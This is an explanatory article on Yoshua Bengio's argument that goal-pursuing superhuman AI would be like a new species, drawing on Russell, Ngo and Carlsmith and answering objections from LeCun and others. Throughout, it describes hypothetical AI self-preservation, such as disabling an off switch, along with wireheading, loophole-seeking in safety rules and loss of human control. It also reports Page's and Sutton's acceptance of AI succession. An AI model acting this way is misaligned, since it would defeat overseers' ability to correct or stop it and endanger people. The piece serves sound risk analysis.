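# Yoshua Bengio's argument that superhuman AI would be like a new species

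## The idea before 2023, and how Bengio came to it

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that building AI agents smarter than people, with goals of their own, could be like creating a new species on Earth. Nobody knows how people would fare alongside such a species, and Bengio thinks it would be too risky to build one to find out. His claim is about what may happen if someone builds such agents before anyone knows how to control them.

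Bengio helped create the technology that now worries him. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, according to the author's note to his article *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). In 2018 he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Today's AI is built on this method, which trains large neural networks on data. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced its second edition. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, has long rejected Bengio's worry, so Bengio's standing does not settle the matter.

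### Agents, goals and alignment

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts in them to achieve goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that also makes plans, adapts when a step turns out differently than expected, and works with little or no human oversight. Agency comes in degrees. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has much less of it than a program that, when told to book a trip, compares flights, pays, and tries another card if the first one fails. Turning a chatbot into an agent can take little work. In 2023, a program called AutoGPT turned a chatbot's language model into an agent that could act on the internet.

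In June 2023, Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* defined superhuman AI as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, but not necessarily on every task.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. A car that takes the order literally will drive at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds that it must respect the speed limit, the car will accelerate and brake as hard as it can and swerve through traffic to keep its speed up. After enough such corrections, it will drive roughly as a skilled person would. Russell worries about systems whose actions affect the whole world, because their first mistake may leave nobody able to correct them again.

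An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps to achieve some other goal. A machine might acquire money, for example, without anything like greed, because money is useful for almost any task. A self-preservation goal is the goal of continuing to run, and so of preventing people from shutting the system down or replacing it. It can arise as an instrumental goal, as in Russell's now-standard example. A robot whose only task is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so the task gives it a reason to disable the switch. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". People can also install a self-preservation goal on purpose, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats as a separate danger.

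### The gorilla problem

Bengio and his co-authors credit the comparison with a species to Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, but it is older than any of them. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the opponents of machinery fear that people are creating their own successors, which will one day be as far above people as people now are above animals. Alan Turing cited the novel in 1951, when he told a Manchester audience to expect machines to take control at some stage. *The Economist*, reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote of "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth".

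The idea reached Bengio in the form that Russell (2019) calls the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible*. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Humans turned out to be more intelligent, which gave them control over their surroundings and other species. The future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow. Russell asks "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

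Russell's gorilla problem is about control, though readers often take more from it. Gorillas still exist but have lost any say in what becomes of them, so the comparison is not a forecast of extinction. Russell does not assert that machines will come to stand over people as people stand over gorillas, only that people should not want to end up in that position. He also compares the arrival of superhuman AI to that of a superior civilisation from space, but sees an important difference in that AI is "something over which we have some say", whereas the gorillas' ancestors had no say in the arrival of humans.

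Russell's case also goes beyond the gorilla comparison. If unease about smarter machines were all one had to go on, he writes, the only plausible response would be to ban the development of general-purpose AI at human level. He expects no such ban, because the economic value at stake runs to thousands of trillions of dollars and the research would be hard to control. Progress happens largely on whiteboards, nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid, and work on harmless tools such as medical diagnosis often yields techniques that also serve general AI. He therefore identifies a specific danger, misalignment, in which a system does what people asked but harms them because the request left out something they care about. King Midas, for example, got exactly what he asked for and starved. Russell also imagines people asking a powerful system to reverse the acidification of the oceans.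 It finds a catalyst that works quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which they had forgotten to tell it to preserve.

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives and have them infer what people want from how people behave, according to the Preposterous Universe podcast page *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. He argues that a machine that stays uncertain about the true objective will be easier to control and more likely to defer to people.

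### The second species argument

Russell leaves his readers with a question. A year later Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had just moved to a doctorate, turned the same thought into an argument whose premises one can doubt separately. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, was dissatisfied with the existing case for worry: the early work fitted modern machine learning badly, and the later work was brief and scattered. He called his version the "second species" argument and noted that Russell's gorilla problem was another name for it. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, Ngo holds, there is a significant chance that all of the following will come true:

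1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals, so that they aim at outcomes people do not want and pursue them at the expense of what people do want.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The conclusion is that humanity would become the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a future worth having.

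Ngo argues that training often rewards goal-directed behaviour, and that a goal a system learned on small tasks may carry over to larger ones. He adds that human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are crude. He thinks whether misaligned agents would gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see inside the systems, how tightly they restrict them once deployed, and how well governments and companies cooperate. He is surest of the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, and least sure of the second, assuming in each case that the earlier premises hold.

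The ranking matters because the probabilities of the premises multiply. If each premise had a probability of 80%, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the second had a probability of only 40%, the total would drop to about 20%. These figures are illustrative, and Ngo gives no probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assigned probabilities to a related chain of six premises and estimated a roughly 5% chance of a catastrophe of this type by 2070. A year later, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He built the longer chain partly because the bare comparison with apes seemed to him "suggestive, but far from airtight".

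The second premise is the weak one because the gorilla problem is about intelligence, and intelligence alone did not put humans where they are. Ngo points out that they also had a relentless drive to survive and thrive, without which they would have got nowhere. A highly intelligent AI with nothing resembling that drive would make a poor second species. Ngo concedes that his reasoning about the goals of AIs may rely too much on anthropomorphism, ascribing human motives to things that may not have them, but he does not see how else anyone could reason about generally intelligent systems. Whether the second premise comes true also depends in good part on what people choose to build.

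### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio had known of the worry for about a decade before he took it up in public. In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an autumn 2023 interview, he told Garrison Lovely that one of his master's students, David Krueger, had been very concerned about it years earlier. Bengio paid little attention. Like most people in machine learning, he thought the danger was far off and that the benefits of AI would come long before it.

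Bengio read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019, before it was published. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he had understood Russell's argument intellectually but still believed that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI had seemed decades to centuries away to him, and the systems in his laboratory were so much less competent than people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also thought that human-level AI would probably work quite differently from those systems, so nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for it.

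In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Bengio joined the public dispute that followed, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records what he thought at the time. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation.

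Russell defended the thesis with a toy model. A robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. It always succeeds unless a person nearby switches it off, which happens with probability *p*, but it also has a button that switches off the person. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Even if *p* is tiny, the robot does best by pressing the button, although nobody has programmed it with hatred or a wish to live.

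LeCun answered that designers would have to be very stupid not to add a safeguard to the objective. He has a point within the toy model, where a penalty *c* for harming the person reduces the payoff of pressing now to 1 − *c*, so pressing now is worth it only when *c* is smaller than *p*. He and Russell disagreed mainly about the world outside the model, where designers would have to think of every such penalty in advance or notice the missing ones in time. LeCun thought people could correct a machine's objectives far more easily than they correct one another's. Russell thought some gap would always remain and that a powerful enough machine would exploit it.

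Bengio, who was partly acting as moderator, took a position between theirs. He wrote that it was not clear people could handle misalignment, but that it seemed reasonable to think they would be able to in the future, and that machines of that kind were "not for tomorrow". He liked Russell's idea of machines that remain uncertain about their objective, and he asked for more research. He also raised a concern of his own, that even good safeguards might not stop one greedy or foolish person from releasing a dangerous system. He was rather more open to the problem in this exchange than he later described himself as having been. In a talk some years later, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that before ChatGPT he had not taken the arguments seriously.

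OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more struck by how well it worked. He concluded that the best systems had essentially mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing and had spent years trying to add to neural networks. As far as he could tell, its makers had used more computing power, along with longer training or more and better data, without changing anything fundamental in the design.

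In the FAQ of June 2023, Bengio wrote that the two systems had shortened his horizon for superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20, which he gave as a 95% confidence interval (2028 to 2043, counted from 2023). The August essay gives the same range with 90% confidence, but for human-level AI. The two terms are closely linked in his argument because Bengio, following Hinton, expects human-level AI to lead almost automatically to superhuman AI. People share information in speech at about 39 bits per second, while computers can copy what one has learned to many others many orders of magnitude faster. A machine that had only the principles of human intelligence would therefore learn faster than any human, and from more data.

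Bengio told Lovely that he then put two ideas together. He had learned from Russell that nobody knew how to make such systems safe, and it now seemed that they might arrive within five years. He signed the spring 2023 open letter calling for more caution with systems beyond GPT-4 and began to read more of the AI safety literature, which left him more pessimistic about control than he had been in 2019.

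ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave Bengio evidence about timing, but he had no new experiment on whether people could control agents smarter than themselves. He acknowledged that nobody has past experience with such machines from which to work out what is safe. He argued that scientists in that position should avoid claims they cannot support, but that people who have to make decisions must still take precautions. His 2019 question had also become more specific. Even if researchers found a safe method, someone could use it unsafely, and a small minority want machines that are independent of people and have their own interests. He spoke of a new species while describing that minority to Lovely.

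## 2023: Bengio states the argument

Bengio set out the argument in two essays on his website and in the Lovely interview. In May 2023, he first tried to show in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that a dangerous AI agent is possible. He made the comparison with a species a month later.

### Why a rogue AI is possible

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. One of his two starting hypotheses is that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. Anyone who rejects this must believe either that intelligence has some supernatural ingredient or that it depends on what brains are made of as well as the computations they carry out.

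The other hypothesis is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because copies of it could share what they learn. It could also use far more power. A brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster like those used to train the best language models of 2023 used around a million watts. Bengio grants that evolution has given brains some learning tricks that AI still lacks.

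Engineers already use reinforcement learning to train systems to pursue goals by rewarding them for results. If both hypotheses hold, people could therefore build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals. Bengio argues that such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Nobody knows how to guarantee that, so people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew how to build a superintelligent one.

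Bengio acknowledges that the step from goals to danger is nearly true by definition. He expects such a system to do major harm if people compete with it for resources or get in its way. For example, a system asked to fix the climate might design a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle. The argument so far establishes that such harm is possible, and how likely it is depends on what people build.

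### What "species" means here

Bengio first makes the comparison in the June 2023 FAQ, replying to an imagined sceptic who thinks it is enough to give an AI the right objective or design it in our image. He answers that such systems would "certainly" have the goal of preserving themselves. Since they would still differ from people, he thinks building them "amounts to creating a new species". In a later answer, he says more cautiously that creating superhuman AIs "may turn out like creating a new species" if people are not careful enough. That autumn he spoke to Lovely about a new species with "its own self interests" that could surpass people in many domains.

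In these passages, calling AI a "species" means three things: it has interests of its own, beginning with its survival; it differs from people, so its interests need not match theirs; and it is more capable than they are. The word does not refer to genes or breeding. The danger depends on all three properties, since a superhuman system with no interests is a tool, and people can switch off a weak system even if it is self-interested.

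"Certainly" is too strong unless the designers copy human drives along with human abilities. In May, Bengio himself advised keeping survival instincts out of AI systems, which makes sense only if designers can leave them out.

Bengio argues that the difference in interests need not be large, because a gap in power amplifies a slight misalignment. People often disagree, but most have comparable intellects, and the weaker can band together, as they do in a democracy. Large corporations already strain that balance. Society wants useful goods from them but can only tell them to maximise profit within the law, so they look for loopholes, lobby to change the law, and sometimes pollute because the fine is smaller than the profit. Unlike a corporation, a sufficiently capable AI might not need people to carry out its plans.

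Paraphrases tend to omit part of this argument. In a cover story for the magazine *Jacobin*, Lovely describes Bengio as suggesting that human-level systems could improve their own capabilities, "functionally creating a new, more intelligent species". This summary includes the superior ability but leaves out the interests that Bengio's argument depends on.

### Where a self-preservation goal could come from

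The most direct route to an AI with a survival goal is deliberate design. Bengio writes that many researchers like the idea of building human-like entities with emotions and even consciousness. Evolution gave every animal a strong survival instinct because those without one died out. That instinct could work while no single animal had massive destructive power, but he sees no reason to expect it to work in a superintelligent machine. Someone could also program an AI with a survival goal, and he asks how anyone could be sure that nobody will. This route does not depend on the weak premise in Ngo's argument, that the AIs will be agents with large goals, because people supply the goal on purpose.

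Self-preservation could also arise as an instrumental goal, as with Russell's coffee robot. Bengio adds the case of wireheading, in which a system finds a way to trigger its own reward without doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which an animal could press a lever to send a pleasurable current into its brain. The animal kept pressing, stopped eating and drinking, and died. An AI that could trigger its own reward might do anything to keep the reward coming, and the rules people had given it could become insignificant by comparison.

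The third route is competition. Companies and armed forces want the most capable systems, thousands of engineers try small changes, and others copy the versions that work best. Bengio expects this process to favour autonomy, because a system that can act in the world can gather more information and learn faster. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarises this as AIs spreading themselves and so becoming more numerous. In Bengio's essay, however, people do the selecting, at least at first, by passing on the recipes for the most powerful systems. People can also reject a product that resists being switched off, provided they notice, so competition is a good reason to expect more autonomy but a weaker one to expect self-preservation. To account for self-preservation, Bengio supposes that one of the competing systems discovers something like wireheading, after which its survival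 becomes its main goal.

In Bengio's simplest scenario, a person who wants to kill a great many people could order a powerful AI to do it, even if the AI had no interests of its own.

### The risk formula

The FAQ keeps malicious orders apart from misaligned agents in a formula for the overall risk. Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its regulations:

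- **PA**: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **PB**: if so, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- **PC**: if so, someone will instruct such an AI in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong self-preservation goal.
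- **PD**: even if one of those two things happens, existing defences will protect humanity.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The product (1 − PB) × (1 − PC) is the chance that nobody does either thing, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that somebody does at least one. The last factor is the chance that the defences fail. Bengio leaves the values to the reader. With invented values of 0.5 for PA, PB and PC and 0.8 for PD, the result is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.075, or 7.5%. The new-species comparison concerns PC. If PB is zero, meaning nobody gives a malicious order, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, or two thirds of the earlier risk.

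The formula treats malicious orders and misaligned agents as independent, but they are probably not, since lax conditions make both more likely. If they always occurred together, the middle factor would be 0.5 instead of 0.75, and the total would again be 5%. PA also excludes a superhuman AI that only the richest companies could afford, so the formula gives no weight to a giant laboratory losing control of its own system.

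PD is the hardest to estimate. It refers to existing defences, but by the time anyone can build a rogue superhuman AI, its opponents may have AIs nearly as capable. Bengio agrees that safe AIs would help. He worries most that an algorithmic improvement could make one system far more capable than all the others, leaving no comparable AI to defend against it.

Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. That is right if each builder is very unlikely to cause a disaster. Suppose 10,000 organisations can build the AI and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it or getting it wrong. The chance that at least one does so is about 63%, and with only ten organisations it falls to 0.1%. But if each has a 1 in 100 chance, cutting their number to ten only lowers the risk from near certainty to about 10%. Restricting access therefore protects well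 against rare malice but much less well against a fault that every builder is likely to repeat, such as misalignment if nobody knows how to align such systems.

### The evidence from extinctions

Bengio cites the extinction of modern humans' hominid relatives, and of more than 900 species in the last 500 years, as examples of what happens when a smarter species appears. He says that smarter species can cause such extinctions inadvertently.

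The figure of 900 is about right for recorded extinctions, and the true number is surely higher, because many species vanished before anyone described them. People caused most of the recorded extinctions, largely by hunting, clearing land and introducing animals to new places. This is good evidence for Bengio's narrower point that a species can wipe out another without hating it or even noticing.

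It is much weaker evidence about intelligence. Rats that came ashore from ships destroyed many island birds, but this isn't attributed to the rats' intelligence. Human intelligence is part of the explanation, since people built the ships, but so are the rats' numbers and appetite and the birds' lack of defences. The hominids are an even less certain case. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and researchers still dispute how much climate, small populations, interbreeding and competition with modern humans each contributed to their extinction. Recorded extinctions also amount to fewer than one in 2,000 of the roughly two million species biologists have described, and nearly all of the surviving species are less intelligent than people.

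Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, went further at a Toronto conference in 2023. He said there were "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* That is fair if exterminating means deliberately destroying a species, though even then there are exceptions. Tasmania's government, for example, paid a bounty for killing thylacines, which are now extinct. The claim also doesn't answer Bengio, whose argument is about side effects. The record shows that a more capable species sometimes wipes out others, but it gives no usable estimate of how often an artificial one would.

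### The gamble

Bengio does not claim to have such an estimate. He told Lovely he did not know what would happen if a new species could overpower people, or whether it would mean extinction, but he did not want humanity to get close to finding out. He prefers "loss of control" to "existential risk" because it covers a range of outcomes. He compares it to losing control of an animal, which may do little damage if it is weak and a great deal if it is strong. Extinction is the extreme case, which he called "hopefully, unlikely".

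In this gamble, a few people would make a choice whose consequences everyone would bear, with unknown odds and possibly no second attempt. In the FAQ, Bengio cites as a precedent the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. He also distinguishes an unlikely danger from an uncertain one. When a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks people should work on the details rather than dismiss it.

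Unknown odds alone would not settle how much of AI's benefit people should give up for safety. Bengio's case is strongest against building the kind of AI he calls a new species, because he believes people can have most of the benefit without it. He thinks an AI that understood the world but had no agency could already be immensely useful.

### Those who accept successors

Lovely asked Bengio about the reported view of Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, that objections to building superintelligent AI are "speciesist", meaning that they unfairly favour humans over machines. Bengio replied that the computer scientist Richard Sutton had made the same arguments and that it gave him the creeps. He said that building machines that pursue their own goals rather than people's was "playing dice with humanity's future". He thought it should be a crime, like human cloning.

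When Lovely asked what the crime would be, Bengio said it would be working towards AI systems that could overpower people and "have their own self interest by design". A law requiring both conditions would not cover most AI research, or even a company whose superhuman system acquired a self-preservation goal by accident. According to the interview's published outline, Bengio wants to criminalise Page's "AI aspirations", which is less precise than what he said.

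Page's view is known only through other people. Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Page argued with Elon Musk at a party in 2013, asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, and called that the next stage of evolution. Tegmark gives a similar account in his book *Life 3.0*, and The Christian Post dates the argument in that book to 2015. According to a *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

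The harshest version comes from Musk alone. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified in court in April 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk traced the company's existence to Page's insult. Two accounts therefore support the claim that Page welcomed digital successors, but the claim that he would accept human extinction depends on the testimony of Musk, who had a stake in the case.

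Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning and, like Bengio, a Turing Award winner. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. He argued that no single authority decides how the world should run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

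Sutton said the outcome could be good or bad, encouraged people to think of AIs as offspring to be proud of, and wanted any change to be voluntary. He has been blunter elsewhere, saying in July 2023 that "we should not resist succession", according to Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. In the *Wall Street Journal* essay, he was asked about AIs deciding to wipe out humanity and answered that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK".

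Sutton and Bengio agree on a good deal. The last step of Sutton's argument is Russell's worry about the gorillas, though Sutton isn't alarmed by it, and the first is the failure of coordination that Bengio hopes laws and treaties can repair. They disagree about whether people can still choose. Bengio's example of human cloning counts against Sutton, since governments have restricted it without any world authority. Sutton's wish for a voluntary change is also hard to reconcile with his own argument, because if power passes to the most intelligent whatever anyone decides, the change doesn't require the consent of the people who lose power.

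The two men's views show that the minority Bengio worries about exists and includes people with the skill or money to act, though they don't prove that anyone is building a machine with a survival goal.

### How Bengio's argument differs from Russell's

Bengio took the problem from Russell and changed it in several places.

| | Russell, 2019 | Bengio, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson from other species | Gorillas still exist but have lost control of their future | Humans have driven less intelligent species extinct, often inadvertently |
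| Source of the dangerous goal | People give a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about | The same, and also people who build in self-interest, and competition that favours autonomy |
| Technical remedy | Machines that remain uncertain about what people want | Possibly Russell's remedy, or AI without goals, but neither helps if someone ignores it |
| Prohibition | Expects no ban on general-purpose AI | Wants to outlaw work on AI that could overpower people and has self-interest by design |

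The first of these differences is less clear in the FAQ. Bengio credits Russell with the example of humans driving gorillas to extinction as a side effect of pursuing goals such as profit, but the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* is about who has control.

Where the goal comes from matters most to the argument. Bengio told Lovely that one does not need "all the complicated arguments" about alignment, because the danger could arise simply from people wanting machines in their own image. LeCun's 2019 objection that only very stupid designers would leave out the safeguards has some force if the omission is accidental, but none if it is deliberate. But Bengio then has to show that someone who wants to build such a machine will have the means and that nobody will stop them. Studies of gorillas can't support that claim, because it is about people and institutions.

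## 2023 to early 2025: objections, replies and a revised comparison

At a debate in Toronto in June 2023, the month of his FAQ, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that it does not, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. LeCun and Mitchell both thought the worry came from attributing human drives to machines. If they are right, the new-species comparison fails, because a system without interests of its own is not a species in Bengio's sense.

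### Drives without evolution

LeCun had made this case with Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but the goal itself has to come from something other than intelligence. Intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns do, but "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination". Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, they argue, and AI systems never went through it, so an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

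LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. In a pre-debate interview published by The Hub (2023), LeCun added that people would build machines to be "subservient to us".

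Animals such as elephants and orangutans show that an intelligent creature need not want to dominate its own kind. But they all try to stay alive, so they are not evidence that a machine would have no reason to keep itself running. Bengio's argument requires only that a machine have such a reason, which he does not derive from evolution. He told The Hub that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, as it is for Russell's coffee robot. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he repeated that people could also give a machine this goal on purpose.

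LeCun replies that people will set AI's goals and will set them well. Bengio's July 2024 essay explains why he doubts this. He considers an AI given a main goal G and a safety specification S, written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve G while satisfying every interpretation of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find an interpretation of S that fits the wording but not the intent, much as a team of lawyers finds a loophole. For example, a system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list without harming any patient might remove everyone who failed to answer a letter. Wireheading is another such loophole, and it also gives the AI a goal of self-preservation.

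The philosopher Maarten Boudry later argued that such reasoning still treats AI too much like an evolved organism. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, the 2026 version of this objection in Human Progress, argues that properly designed systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee unless someone tells it to stop has no reason to disable its off switch. This argument works if the robot has that goal. But Bengio argues that engineers design how a system learns and do not directly design what it does, so they may not know which goal it has.

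Mitchell's version of the objection, which she gave to The Hub, was that people cannot help projecting agency and goals onto a machine that talks. Her example was a widely reported story that GPT-4 had hired a worker online to solve a captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. She looked into it and found that a person had suggested hiring someone and had typed everything in. The model could not use the web. Her finding is a good reason to check such stories closely. But she also said that AI systems were only tools with no agency of their own, and that description fits less well now. By early 2025, as Bengio and colleagues noted, the leading companies were concentrating on agents meant to plan and act across almost all human tasks.

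People can also project kindness onto AI. In April 2024 Mitchell told the newspaper *El País* that she did not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025). Bengio thinks it would be a mistake to assume that future AI will share people's base instincts, and he uses this point against those who expect it to be kind. He accepts much of LeCun's premise but draws the opposite conclusion. Evolution gave people aggression, but it also gave them sympathy and restraint, which a machine might lack.

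Bengio also argues that the danger depends on what a system can do and what it aims at, not on whether it is conscious. A chess program can win without feeling anything, as far as anyone knows. Bengio and colleagues say that malice isn't necessary either, since the systems in their scenarios are only trying to achieve their goals. They also suggest that anthropomorphism could itself create the danger, by tempting well-meaning people to design AI "in our image", with a survival goal. In July 2024, Bengio called a goal supplied by people the simplest case. The 2025 paper shifts the emphasis slightly, giving instrumental goals as the principal reason to expect self-preservation.

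The Toronto audience moved slightly towards the sceptics. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that the audience backed the resolution 67% to 33% beforehand, and that 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the closing votes by email. The final count was 64% to 36%, still a majority for Bengio's side, but Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records the result as a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Nobody knows how many people replied to the email, so the three-point shift could easily be noise, and the vote is in any case little evidence of which side was right.

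Von Wendt's table of the speakers' positions originally put Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected this in the comments, saying that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among reinforcement-learning researchers at a workshop.

### Apes did not design people

Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but has two objections to the comparison with apes. First, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Second, humans needed culture and technology built up over many generations, as well as intelligence, to gain that kind of control. Carlsmith adds that a single uneducated human would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

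This counts against any simple rule that the smarter species dominates. It is less reassuring about AI, which would not have to build a culture from nothing because language models learn from what people have already written. Carlsmith also points out that artificial agents could form groups and use technology too.

He gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control many aspects of how they build AI. He says it is a further question whether that control will be good enough. Evolution is a discouraging precedent because it selected for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

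LeCun is more confident that engineers will make AI safe, as they did jet engines, through long, careful work on systems that start out much less intelligent than people. He thinks that if they could not make it safe, they would not build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars. But a faulty jet engine does not resist repair, as a superhuman AI might. Carlsmith makes the same point with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Nuclear-powered cars were also easy to give up, since nobody was making much money from them.

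Bengio replies that the "we" who design AI are many rival companies and states. If humanity could coordinate perfectly, he writes, it would not strictly need to solve alignment, because everyone could refrain from building anything that might escape control. He cites the drug thalidomide and the fossil fuel companies as cases where profit conflicted with public safety, and he thinks uncertainty about the future makes it easy for developers to persuade themselves that they will find a solution in time. Carlsmith's objection seriously weakens the gorilla comparison on its own, but it weakens Bengio's argument much less, because he has argued since 2023 that the danger lies in what designers may choose.

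### Would good AIs restrain bad ones?

LeCun does not deny that some people will misuse AI, but he told The Hub that the good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded" and will have more powerful AI. He noted that social media companies already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

Bengio answers that a well-meaning owner's AI may still behave badly, so there may be fewer AIs on the good side than it seems. He also thinks numbers may matter less than the balance between attack and defence. An attacker could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders would still have to find a cure. People rarely use such weapons partly because a pathogen can infect whoever releases it and may mutate beyond any cure they have prepared, but that risk would not deter a machine.

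Suppose ten rogue AIs each make one attack, and the defences stop any given attack 99% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Having ten times as many good AIs would not lower that chance unless they stopped a larger share of attacks. LeCun's example is a poor guide here, because a filter is still useful if it misses one hateful post in a hundred, while a defence against engineered plagues may not be if it misses even one.

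However, a self-preserving AI that still needed people to run its power stations would endanger itself by killing them. The plague in Bengio's example therefore makes sense only for an AI that can manage without people or does not care about surviving.

### A tool inside institutions

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a rival population altogether. According to Thompson's summary in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. On this view, AI is something that hospitals, banks and armies adopt, usually slowly and under rules that people can change.

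They also think that people can control AI without first aligning it. A bank does not need its cashiers to share its values, because it limits what they can withdraw and audits the books. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this and their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. The bank's method works because the auditors understand the accounts at least as well as the cashiers do, and it would be less reliable if the cashiers were much cleverer.

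Bengio agrees that a tool is not a rival. His 2025 paper, published two months before the Princeton essay, uses the degree of agency to distinguish a "dangerous competitor" from a "useful tool". The dispute is therefore about whether institutions will keep AI as a tool. Tegmark gave a reason to doubt that they will in his own Hub interview, saying that companies that let AI make their decisions may outcompete those that do not, and that the same could be true of armies and governments. Mitchell answered that she saw no evidence of AI becoming capable enough to replace people in every part of life.

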